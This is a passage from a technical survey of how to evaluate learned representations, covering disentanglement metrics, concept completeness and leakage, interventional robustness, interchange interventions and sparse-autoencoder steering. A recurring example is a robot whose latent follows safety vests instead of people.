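The MCC of a mixed code provably tends to 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated, whether positively or negatively. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem, since it was near zero after even moderate mixing and so hardly distinguished a code that had kept all the information from a useless one. The MIG of a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

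When the researchers removed factors from the code, MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one of ten left, because it averages only over the pairs it can form. R² fell in proportion to the number of missing factors. According to a proof in the paper, DCI disentanglement approaches 1 however many factors are missing, but in one experiment it declined steadily. The conflict may come from how missing factors are weighted. If an implementation uses raw importances, a factor that no latent predicts has almost no weight, but if it rescales each factor's importances to add up to 1, chance associations with that factor get full weight.

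Adding latents raised some scores and lowered others. When every latent was a linear mixture of all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were as mixed as before. When each factor was split over several latents of its own, as an angle can be split into a sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained fully recoverable. The metrics were all stable only when the extra latents were plain copies.

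For random numbers, MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. It pairs each factor with whichever latent happens to correlate best, and with few samples some chance correlation is always large. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. But their approximate lower bound for the score of noise, with m latents and n samples, is

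√( 2 ln m / n )

which gives 0.48 for 10 latents and 20 samples but only 0.11 for 500 latents and 1,000 samples. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the figure of 0.83 is mainly a warning about small samples. People who study large language models do sometimes have only a few hundred labelled samples for thousands of latents. For 4,096 latents and 300 samples, the formula gives 0.24, which is enough to make a weak match look real.

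The study covers neither discrete factors, such as the presence or absence of a person, nor encoders with random outputs. The formula for r still applies to the robot because it uses only variances and correlations.

### When laws tie the factors together

Joshi and colleagues also question the idea of a fixed number of true factors. They describe a current that flows through a resistor, with sensors that record the state of the circuit. Four quantities influence the readings: the surrounding temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. People can measure all four separately but cannot vary them separately, because two laws connect them:

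R = R₀ · (1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = I · R

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is a property of the material. The four factors have only two degrees of freedom, so a model with one latent for temperature and one for current loses no information. A model with one latent per factor is equally correct. Which description is better depends on the task.

R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 when the code dropped a redundant factor that was a function of a single other factor. When the dropped factor was determined by several others together, as voltage is, every metric fell as much as when the code dropped an independent factor.

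A robot's factors are similarly related, since the time until it reaches a person is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the list of factors includes all three, a model with latents for distance and speed would get a misleadingly low R², at least with a probe that cannot learn division.

### Scoring codes when factors are correlated

Joshi and colleagues recommend also computing every score for a random encoder of the same size, and stating whether the factors are correlated and how many latents there are per factor. They consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many latents as factors. When there are more latents than factors, they advise using several metrics and comparing the results with those of a code of matching size. When the factors are correlated, they prefer R².

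The last piece of advice would not protect the robot's engineers, because R² is unaffected by correlation between factors only if the code retains all of them. For latent B alone, the R² for "person" is 0.92 at the training site and 0 at the new one. R² can also be high when the latents are linear mixtures of the factors, so it can't show that a latent is dedicated to people.

A conditional test comes closer to what they need. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes one called T-MEX. Researchers first write down which latent should depend on which factor. For each pair, a statistical test then checks whether the latent still depends on the factor once all other factors are known. The score is the number of pairs where the result differs from the expectation. Like conditional probing with a vest detector as the baseline, T-MEX would not identify latent B as a person detector.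 The mixed code would differ from the expectation on two of its four pairs at both sites. Here too, only the rare exceptions in the training data provide evidence, so the test needs many frames. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX did not fully satisfy any of their four properties, though its score for perfect codes barely changed with correlation.

Another remedy is to change the test data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trained its models on correlated factors but scored them on test sets without the correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) correlated one to three pairs of factors in a dataset of rendered shapes. DCI fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs, and the FactorVAE score stayed between 0.93 and 1.00. Such experiments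 are possible when researchers control how the factors combine.

### A complete list of factors

All these scores except MCC between two trained models need a list of factors and their true values. This is feasible in some parts of robotics. *GDLAM* (2026) computes MIG and DCI for a model of robot actions against seven factors, six for the movement of the arm's tip and one for the gripper. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a camera may see on a building site.

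An incomplete list of factors can reverse the ranking of two codes. Suppose the engineers label only people, because the safety rule mentions nothing else. At the training site, the perfect code (A, B) has a MIG of 0.14. A code with latent B and a constant in place of A has a MIG of 0.86, because B is informative about people there and no other latent is, so the engineers would prefer the model that detects only vests. DCI disentanglement is undefined for a single factor, because its formula would need a logarithm to base 1.

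Without labels, researchers usually change one latent at a time and look at how the reconstructed image changes. Kim and Mnih find this useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing models. They call for a reliable score that doesn't require the true factors. Chen and colleagues used the method on photographs of celebrities and named 15 attributes that their model had found without labels. They reported that a single latent represented both moustaches and glasses.

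## Concept completeness and concept leakage

Concept completeness is the degree to which a set of concepts suffices to reproduce a model's predictions. It comes from research on explaining models to people, where a list of three concepts is misleading if the predictions depend mostly on a fourth. It differs from DCI completeness, which concerns single latents, and from disentanglement scores in general, which compare latents with a list of factors and ignore what the model outputs.

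### How to compute the score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the score. They split a trained network at one layer. The first part turns an input x into a vector φ(x), and the second part, h, turns that vector into the output. Each concept is a direction in the layer, which researchers can find by fitting a linear classifier to labelled examples or by searching without labels. The calculation has four steps:

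1. For each input, take the dot product of φ(x) with every concept vector, and set values below a threshold to zero. These are the concept scores.
2. Train a map g that turns the concept scores back into a full vector for the layer. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units.
3. Pass that vector through h, which stays unchanged, and record the accuracy.
4. Compare it with the accuracy of the original model, after subtracting chance from both:

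η = (accuracy of h(g(concept scores)) with the best g − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance)

If η is 0, the concepts predict no better than guessing, and if it is 1, they predict as well as the whole layer.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, not of the individual concepts in it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of ten independent coin flips come up heads. All ten flips together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the missing flip can always reverse the answer.

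As with probe accuracy, a rare output can inflate the score. If a model outputs "stop" in one frame out of a thousand and chance is set at 50%, even an irrelevant concept scores 0.998. Subtracting the accuracy of the best constant answer instead of 50% avoids this.

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, nobody needs to train g. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, code the concept c and the output as +1 or −1 and prove that the best accuracy is

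½ + ½ · Σ over both values of c: P(c) · | average output among inputs with that c |

The best g maps each value of the concept to the model's more common output for that value. Feng and colleagues compare g's predictions with the model's outputs instead of the correct labels, because they want to explain the model whether or not it is right. Their formula needs only concept labels and outputs, so it also applies to models whose latents can't be inspected.

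### Full marks for a vest

Suppose the robot's model decides whether to stop by latent B alone, although latent A is present in the same layer. Measured against the model's own outputs, the completeness scores are:

| Concept vectors | Training site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

B is fully complete at both sites, but it still needs a name. The usual way to choose one is to show annotators the inputs with the highest concept scores and ask what the inputs have in common. At the training site, 98% of the frames with a high B contain a person. If annotators see ten of these frames, there is an 82% chance that all ten show a person in a vest, and the annotators could easily settle on "person". The fact that B is sufficient for the model's output is therefore no evidence that its name is right.

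A high score doesn't show that the model uses a latent either, since A scores 0.96 in training although the model doesn't use it. Under the original definition, which uses correct labels in place of the model's outputs, A scores (1 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5) ≈ 1.04. The score can exceed 1 because g can copy the value of A into the place where h reads B, which makes the model more accurate. At the new site, the original score is undefined, because the model is right only half the time and the denominator is zero.

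### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues also proposed ConceptSHAP, which divides the completeness of a set among its members. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. For m concepts, the credit of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ over sets S of other concepts: |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

This is the average amount by which concept i raises completeness if one adds the concepts in random order. With two concepts there are only two orders, so for the robot at the training site

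s_A = ½ · (0.96 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.48

s_B = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.96) = 0.52

A gets almost half the credit for decisions that it does not affect. At the new site, the same calculation gives 0 for A and 1 for B.

Shapley values are the only division of credit that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal credit, a concept that never raises completeness gets none, and the credits for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the weighted sums of the credits. The third condition does not prevent a latent from getting credit through its correlation with another. A raises completeness when it is added first, because it predicts B well.

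### What the original experiments found

The 2019 paper used the score to search for concepts without labels. Its algorithm looks for distinct directions that make completeness high, and keeps the image patches closest to each direction similar to one another. In a test, each artificial image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. Volunteers looked at the patches for each direction and named their common shape. They identified all five relevant shapes from the new method's directions, and an average of 3.9 from those of the next best method, principal component analysis.

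The search produced 53 concepts from photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One concept, whose patches showed grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which often appear on grassland in these photographs. Grass may well be a spurious correlate of these animals, so an engineer would want the search to find it.

For a classifier of film reviews, a set of four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two were negative and two positive, judging by the phrases closest to them. When the researchers added phrases from the first negative concept to the end of test reviews, the average predicted score fell from 0.52 to 0.10. Phrases from the second negative concept lowered it only to 0.36, although that concept had slightly more ConceptSHAP credit. A concept's credit for completeness therefore doesn't measure how strongly it changes the classifier's output.

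### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can build concepts into a model instead of looking for them in a finished one. In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input, and a head predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. A person can read the concept predictions and correct a wrong one, and the output changes accordingly. The concept units are complete by design, since the head receives nothing else, but they may not represent the concepts they are named after.

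*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard models from soft ones. In a hard model, the encoder and the head are trained separately, and each concept prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. In a soft model, they are trained together, and the encoder passes probabilities to the head. This joint training minimises the error on the final label plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ puts little weight on getting the concepts right.

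A soft unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a robot has to brake early if a person is ahead and the floor is wet. Each condition holds in half the frames, independently of the other, and "person ahead" is the only concept on the list. A head given only the true value of that concept can be right about braking in at most 75% of frames. But training could produce a unit that outputs 0.99 for a person on a wet floor, 0.90 for a person on a dry floor and 0.01 for no person. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit detects people perfectly, and the head can predict braking perfectly by separating 0.99 from 0.90. If a supervisor then corrects a missed person by setting the unit to 1, the head will also treat the floor as wet.

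This is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the underlying problem with two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it contains only that information. Concept accuracy tests whether a unit is sufficient for its concept, but not whether it is minimal.

### Measures of leakage

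Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage (CTL) as the additional information that a predicted concept ĉ carries about the label y, compared with the concept's true value c:

CTL = max( 0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ) / H(y)

They average this over all concepts. In the braking example, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept provides 0.31 of those bits and the unit provides all 0.81, so CTL is 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do.

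Accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models on rendered shapes that differed only in λ and had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When all predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the first model was as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

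Leakage tends to increase when the concept list is less complete. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts from the list, even a head given the true values of the rest could not do the task well. Soft models trained on the shortened lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. A model trained to predict the label stores the missing information in whatever units it has.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much all the units together add once the true concepts are known:

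leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is conditional probing with the true concepts as the baseline. In the braking example it gives half a bit. The researchers' estimates depended on the type of classifier used as the probe and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the quantity itself.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage without estimating information. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, and start with the least relevant. If the predicted values of irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the units leak. They studied bottleneck models that take their concept labels from vision-language models instead of people, and found no strong link between the bottleneck models' accuracy and the quality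 of their concepts.

### Impurity scores

An older pair of scores tests whether units carry information about other concepts on the list. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, train a small network for every pair of concepts i and j to predict the true value of j from unit i. The results, measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), form a matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), contains the results with the true value of i in place of the unit. With k concepts,

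OIS = (2/k) · ‖ π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c) ‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. An OIS of 0 means that each unit predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its own concept's true value does, so natural correlations between concepts do not count against a model.

The niche impurity score (NIS) accounts for information spread across several units. For each concept, a classifier predicts the concept using only the units whose correlation with it does not exceed a threshold. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds. It is about 0.5 if the remaining units contain nothing about the concept and 1 if they determine it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still used both scores in 2026.

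Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the scores on two artificial codes for five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure code, each unit takes a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. The impure code divides each range into 16 slots, and the slot containing the value reveals the other four concepts. OIS rose from 4.7% for the pure code to 22.6% for the impure one. MIG was 99.9% for both, and DCI disentanglement fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%.

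They also took a dataset of simple shapes and gave 75% of the training images a background colour that matched the class. A bottleneck model trained on these images predicted the concepts about as accurately as one trained on the original images, even on test images without the colours. But it predicted the class much less accurately on those test images, and both its impurity scores were higher. The researchers suspect that its units also encoded the background.

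Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was well above zero and NIS was very high for hard models, which by their definition can't leak. OIS also varied a lot between repeated measurements of the same model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows that neither score detects a unit that relies on the wrong part of an image, since both only compare predictions with labels.

### Results from 2026

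*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six bottleneck models on several datasets. One of these, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. The last column of the table shows completeness, calculated from the models' accuracies with the model without a bottleneck as the reference and chance at 1/158.

| Basis of the prediction | Task accuracy | Completeness |
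|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no bottleneck | 77% | 1 |
| True part labels | about 12% | 0.15 |
| Hard bottleneck models | 9–10% | 0.11–0.12 |
| Soft bottleneck models | 71–75% | 0.92–0.97 |

All the bottleneck models had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99%. The soft units named after the parts explain nearly all of the task, although the part labels explain little of it. Anyone who computed completeness from the units would wrongly conclude that 40 parts are enough to recognise 158 kinds of object.

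A leakage score near zero can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept units, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concept units don't need to carry extra information.

Leakage scores also fail to detect the robot's vest problem. Suppose a bottleneck model uses latent B as its "person" unit, and the label is "stop if a person is ahead". B carries less information about the label than the true concept does, so CTL is 0 at both sites. Parisini and colleagues treat such a shortfall as poor concept learning, not leakage. If the concept list also includes "vest", and the model has a perfect unit for it, OIS is 0.03 at the training site and 0.71 at the new one. OIS clearly detects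 the substitution of B for "person" only when people and vests vary independently.

Real bottleneck models can have the same fault. Alshami and colleagues used synthetic images, in which one attribute of a bird was replaced by another, to test models trained on bird photographs. Most of the models had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs, but they detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, probably because they had memorised which attributes go with each species.

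### Alignment with a human observer

None of these scores involves the person who has to understand a unit's name. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, include that person in their definition of alignment. They imagine an observer with a set of knobs, one for each concept the observer understands, and a display of the latents. The observer turns the knob for "person", watches which latent moves, and gives it that name. A representation is aligned with the observer's concepts if two conditions hold:

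- Each latent that people are supposed to read depends on only one concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, the latent does not change, whatever happens to the others.
- As the concept increases, the latent on average always rises or always falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second excludes latents that depend on a single concept in a way nobody could understand, such as one that shuffles all distances into a random order. An extended definition allows groups of latents, so it can cover a direction stored as a sine and a cosine.

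Latent B fails this test for "person" even at the training site. If the observer adds or removes a person but leaves the vest in place, B does not change, so the name doesn't transfer. Turning a knob breaks the correlation between people and vests that distorts the other scores. But the engineers need a simulator or staged scenes to turn the knobs, and the result holds only for the range of scenes they try.

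Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned latents cannot leak, and describe how leakage can appear when the data change. In their example, a model learns the shape and size of objects that are always in the centre of the image. When the objects later appear near the edges, the same latents may also reveal their position. A latent stays aligned under any monotonic transformation, so alignment does not guarantee that a frozen threshold remains correct.

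The definition depends on the observer. A doctor can use the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but most patients can't. If a site manager counts the driver of a parked digger as a person ahead of the robot and an engineer doesn't, they would turn the same knob differently.

### A warning about missing concepts

Completeness is most useful to safety engineers when it is low and computed from human labels instead of latents. The engineers label each frame for every concept in their specification and measure how well these labels reproduce the model's decisions. If the labels reproduce them poorly, the decisions may depend on something the specification omits. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, advise users with a low score to label more concepts that might be relevant.

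For the robot that stops for vests, the label "person ahead" has a completeness of 0.96 at the training site. With 1,000 frames, the standard error is about 0.01, so the shortfall from 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the label "vest" raises the score to 1, which suggests that "vest" is the missing concept. "Person ahead" would score 1 on its own if everyone on the site wore a vest and no vest ever appeared without a person.

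The shortfall in completeness is a poor guide to the danger. A model that follows people but makes random mistakes in 5% of frames has a completeness of 0.90, lower than the model that follows vests. The engineers can tell the two apart by looking at the frames where the decision and the label disagree. If the model follows vests, all of these frames show a person without a vest or a vest that no one is wearing, whereas random mistakes also occur in other frames.

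## Tests that intervene on the world or on the latent

At the training site, only one frame in fifty shows a person without a vest or a vest without a person. Nearly all the differences between latent A and latent B appear in those frames. So far the engineers have waited for such frames to occur, but they can also stage them.

Most of the scores described so far are correlational. They measure how a latent and a concept vary together in one collection of frames. Latent B, for example, scores well for "person" at the training site because of how people dress there.

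An intervention is a deliberate change to one property of the input, or to one latent, with the rest held fixed. Researchers can change the input to test what a latent responds to, or change the latent to test how it affects the model's behavior. The tracking claim is about what a latent responds to, so changes to the input test it more directly.

### Pairs of scenes that differ in one property

To test for the vest, the engineers photograph a colleague in front of the robot with and without a vest. Two inputs that differ in a single property form a counterfactual pair. Latent B changes in every pair, while latent A stays the same. The engineers then hang a vest on a fence and photograph it with and without the colleague next to it. This time only A changes, and it does so in every pair. They need both tests because a latent that is always 0 would also stay the same when the vest comes off.

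A few pairs are enough to tell A from B even if the latents are imperfect. Suppose again that A is wrong in a random 5% of frames, so that B is the more accurate latent on training data. If the errors in the two photographs are independent, A changes in 9.5% of vest pairs. The chance that it changes in all of three pairs is below one in a thousand, while B changes in all three. With ordinary training frames, the engineers would need 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception.

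Each photograph also directly tests the frozen readout. If the readout misses the colleague without a vest, it fails in a case that the safety rule covers. But the error share δ can't be estimated from the pairs, because staged scenes are not a random sample of what the robot will meet. The pairs also cover only the properties that somebody thought of, as do the simple baselines for probes.

### The interventional robustness score

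Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this kind of test into a number, the interventional robustness score (IRS). It applies to a latent, a concept and a set of other factors that should make no difference:

1. Set the concept to one value, let the other factors vary as usual, and record the latent's average.
2. Keep the concept at that value, set the other factors to a particular combination, and record how far the average moves.
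3. Find the largest movement over all combinations, and average this over the values of the concept.
4. Divide by the largest movement that occurs when nothing is held fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

IRS = 1 − (worst movement with the concept fixed) / (worst movement with nothing fixed)

With a person in the scene, B averages 0.5, because a vest is in view half the time. Adding or removing the vest moves B 0.5 away from that average. This is also the furthest B gets from its overall average, so its IRS for "person" is 0. Latent A doesn't move, so its IRS is 1. The mixed latent 2A + B has an IRS of 0.67. These values are the same at both sites, because the first step uses how common vests are overall, not how common they are on people.

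Engineers can estimate the score from recorded frames that are labeled for every factor. They average the latent for each combination of factor values, then weight the combinations as if the factors were independent. A thousand training frames contain about ten people without vests and ten vests without people, which is enough for a latent as clear-cut as B. This becomes impractical with many factors because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

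The estimate also assumes that factors may share a cause but do not affect one another. Suter and colleagues give the example of a shared cause in a 3D printer that can print some shapes only in certain colours. This assumption fits vests poorly because adding a person usually adds a vest. Staged pairs avoid the problem because the engineers control both the person and the vest.

In experiments with simple shapes, Suter and colleagues compared five kinds of autoencoder. The one with the highest IRS (0.72) had the lowest DCI disentanglement (0.16), partly because the two scores treat inactive latents differently. In another model, one latent followed the shape's size almost linearly. It ranked in the top 18% of all latents on the DCI measure but in the bottom 4% on IRS, because moving or rotating the shape also changed the latent considerably. Scores based on averages over pairs of variables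 can miss such effects if they are rare or several factors produce them together.

If the site itself counts as a factor, the IRS measures how far a latent moves when only the site changes, which comes close to testing the tracking claim. Suter and colleagues suggest choosing the most predictive latents among those that reach a minimum robustness. The choice has to include prediction because the IRS compares averages, where random errors cancel out. For example, a latent that is wrong in a random 30% of frames, whatever people wear, still has an IRS of 1.

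### Swapping a latent between two inputs

Holding the sentiment neuron at a fixed value to change the tone of the network's reviews was an intervention on a latent. The theory of causal abstraction makes such experiments more systematic. Researchers compare a network with a simple algorithm that people can understand, and check whether the same change has the same effect in both.

The basic operation is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and store the value of a latent. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace the latent's value with the stored one. They make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable that the latent supposedly stands for. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap.

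Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example. The algorithm stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, in two variables and outputs "true" if both are 1. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first variable. The algorithm has two ones and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network disagrees with the algorithm in six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%, although it never makes a mistake on the task. One step of training on such a swap raised the IIA to 100%.

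In the robot example, suppose again that the model's decision whether to stop depends only on latent B. The algorithm is "stop if a person is ahead", and we take each latent in turn as the candidate for "person".

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, training site | 100% | 98% |
| Changes when only the vest changes | never | always |
| Changes when only the person changes | always | never |
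| IIA, training site | 50% | 98% |
| IIA, new site | 50% | 50% |

A's IIA is no better than chance because swapping A has no effect on the model. That result is correct and useful, but a monitor that reads A would still be right at both sites. B's IIA in training is the same as its probe accuracy, and for the same reason, which is that the source frame nearly always shows either a person in a vest or no person and no vest. Swapping latents establishes that the model uses B, but not that B stands for a person, unless the source frames include people without vests. It also doesn't supply a readout. *PLOT* (2026), which uses the same definition of IIA, points out that specifying an intervention is different from mapping a network's internal values to values of the algorithm's variables.

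### Where to make the edit

Concepts in real networks are often spread over many latents, so researchers first have to find the part to swap. Distributed alignment search uses labels to learn a rotation of the representation after which a few coordinates should hold the concept. It keeps the network frozen and adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends IIA to these rotated coordinates.

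Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the representations x of a frozen model. Its encoder turns x into a list of numbers f, usually longer than x, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. The penalty drives most entries to zero for any given input, and researchers hope that each remaining entry, or feature, stands for one concept. Some versions use no penalty and keep only the k largest entries. After training, researchers still need labelled examples to match features to concepts.

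### Edits that change one thing only

An edit that changes the target attribute may also change others. *RAVEL* (2024), by Huang, Wu and colleagues, measures the two effects separately, using facts about cities and other entities that a language model predicts correctly. In one example, the researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of its representation that should encode the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". With the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer "French" unchanged. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target changes as intended, and the Isolation score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

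| Method, applied to Llama2-7B | Score on unseen cities and other entities | Score on unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation of 1, so the result for the sparse autoencoder is poor. Replacing a larger part of the representation generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, remained entangled under all five methods that used labels, while language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. An engineer who finds an entangled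 pair probably can't edit one attribute without changing the other. *SAEBench* (2025) has since made the Cause and Isolation test part of a standard set for sparse autoencoders.

Averaging the two parts gives a score of one half to an edit that does nothing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the harmonic mean, which is 0 if either part is 0. The paper studies edits that use a probe to change a property in the language model BERT. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb depends on whether "boy" is singular, and an edit to that property should not affect whether "keys" is plural. Separate probes measured how thoroughly each edit changed the first property and how well it left the second unchanged. The paper calls these completeness and selectivity, terms that have other meanings elsewhere in this field.

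| Edit in BERT's last layer | Thoroughness | Sparing of the other property | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear, sets the opposite value (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear, removes the property (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear, removes the property (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were more thorough but had more side effects, and no method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in the first nine layers. Setting a property to its opposite value consistently worked better than removing it, perhaps because removal creates a state that no input could produce: English has no sentence in which "boy" is neither singular nor plural. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. The new method it introduced was perfectly thorough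 and had the best harmonic mean on most of the grammatical tests.

Canby and colleagues trained the separate probes on sentences in which the two properties were independent. If the properties had been correlated, the probe for one could have relied partly on the other, just as a probe fitted at the robot's training site can rely on vests. It could then have misjudged the side effects.

### Four concepts in one sentence

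*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares correlational scores with interventions most directly. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The training set had 382,459 sentences, and the researchers could control how often two concept values, such as "science" and "positive", occurred together.

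The experiment ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the latents. Linear probes, which use labels, served as a reference. The probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between the two chosen values reached about 0.9, after which their accuracy dropped sharply. A type of autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of sentences was less accurate, but its accuracy stayed steady even when the two values were perfectly correlated.

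The autoencoders had high DCI scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low scores for completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to get close to its best performance. The researchers therefore expected that changing a feature might not affect its concept enough, but would have little effect on other concepts.

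To test this, they picked the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data, a procedure known as steering. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far the log-odds of every concept value moved. The selectivity of a feature is

selectivity = | change in the target value | / Σ | changes in the values of other concepts |

A selectivity of 1 means that the effect on the target equals all the side effects combined. Each feature pushed its own concept in the right direction, but the average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the correlation in the training data.

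| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Keeps the k largest features | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Keeps the k largest features | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

These selectivity figures look worse than they are because the denominator sums many side effects. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so a feature for one value can affect seven to nine others. If it changed all of them as much as its target, its selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.25, a typical side effect is about half as large as the effect on the target, and at 0.84 it is about 15% as large. The best single features reached 1.29. Even so, the high disentanglement scores did not reflect side effects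 this large.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether interference between features inside the model could explain why steering one feature moves several concepts. They steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. So each feature by itself moves several concepts, and the absence of interactions between two features doesn't show that either is selective.

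Another explanation is that the researchers picked the wrong features. Earlier work had found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. When the researchers instead chose the features with the greatest estimated effect on the output, the effects were much larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower.

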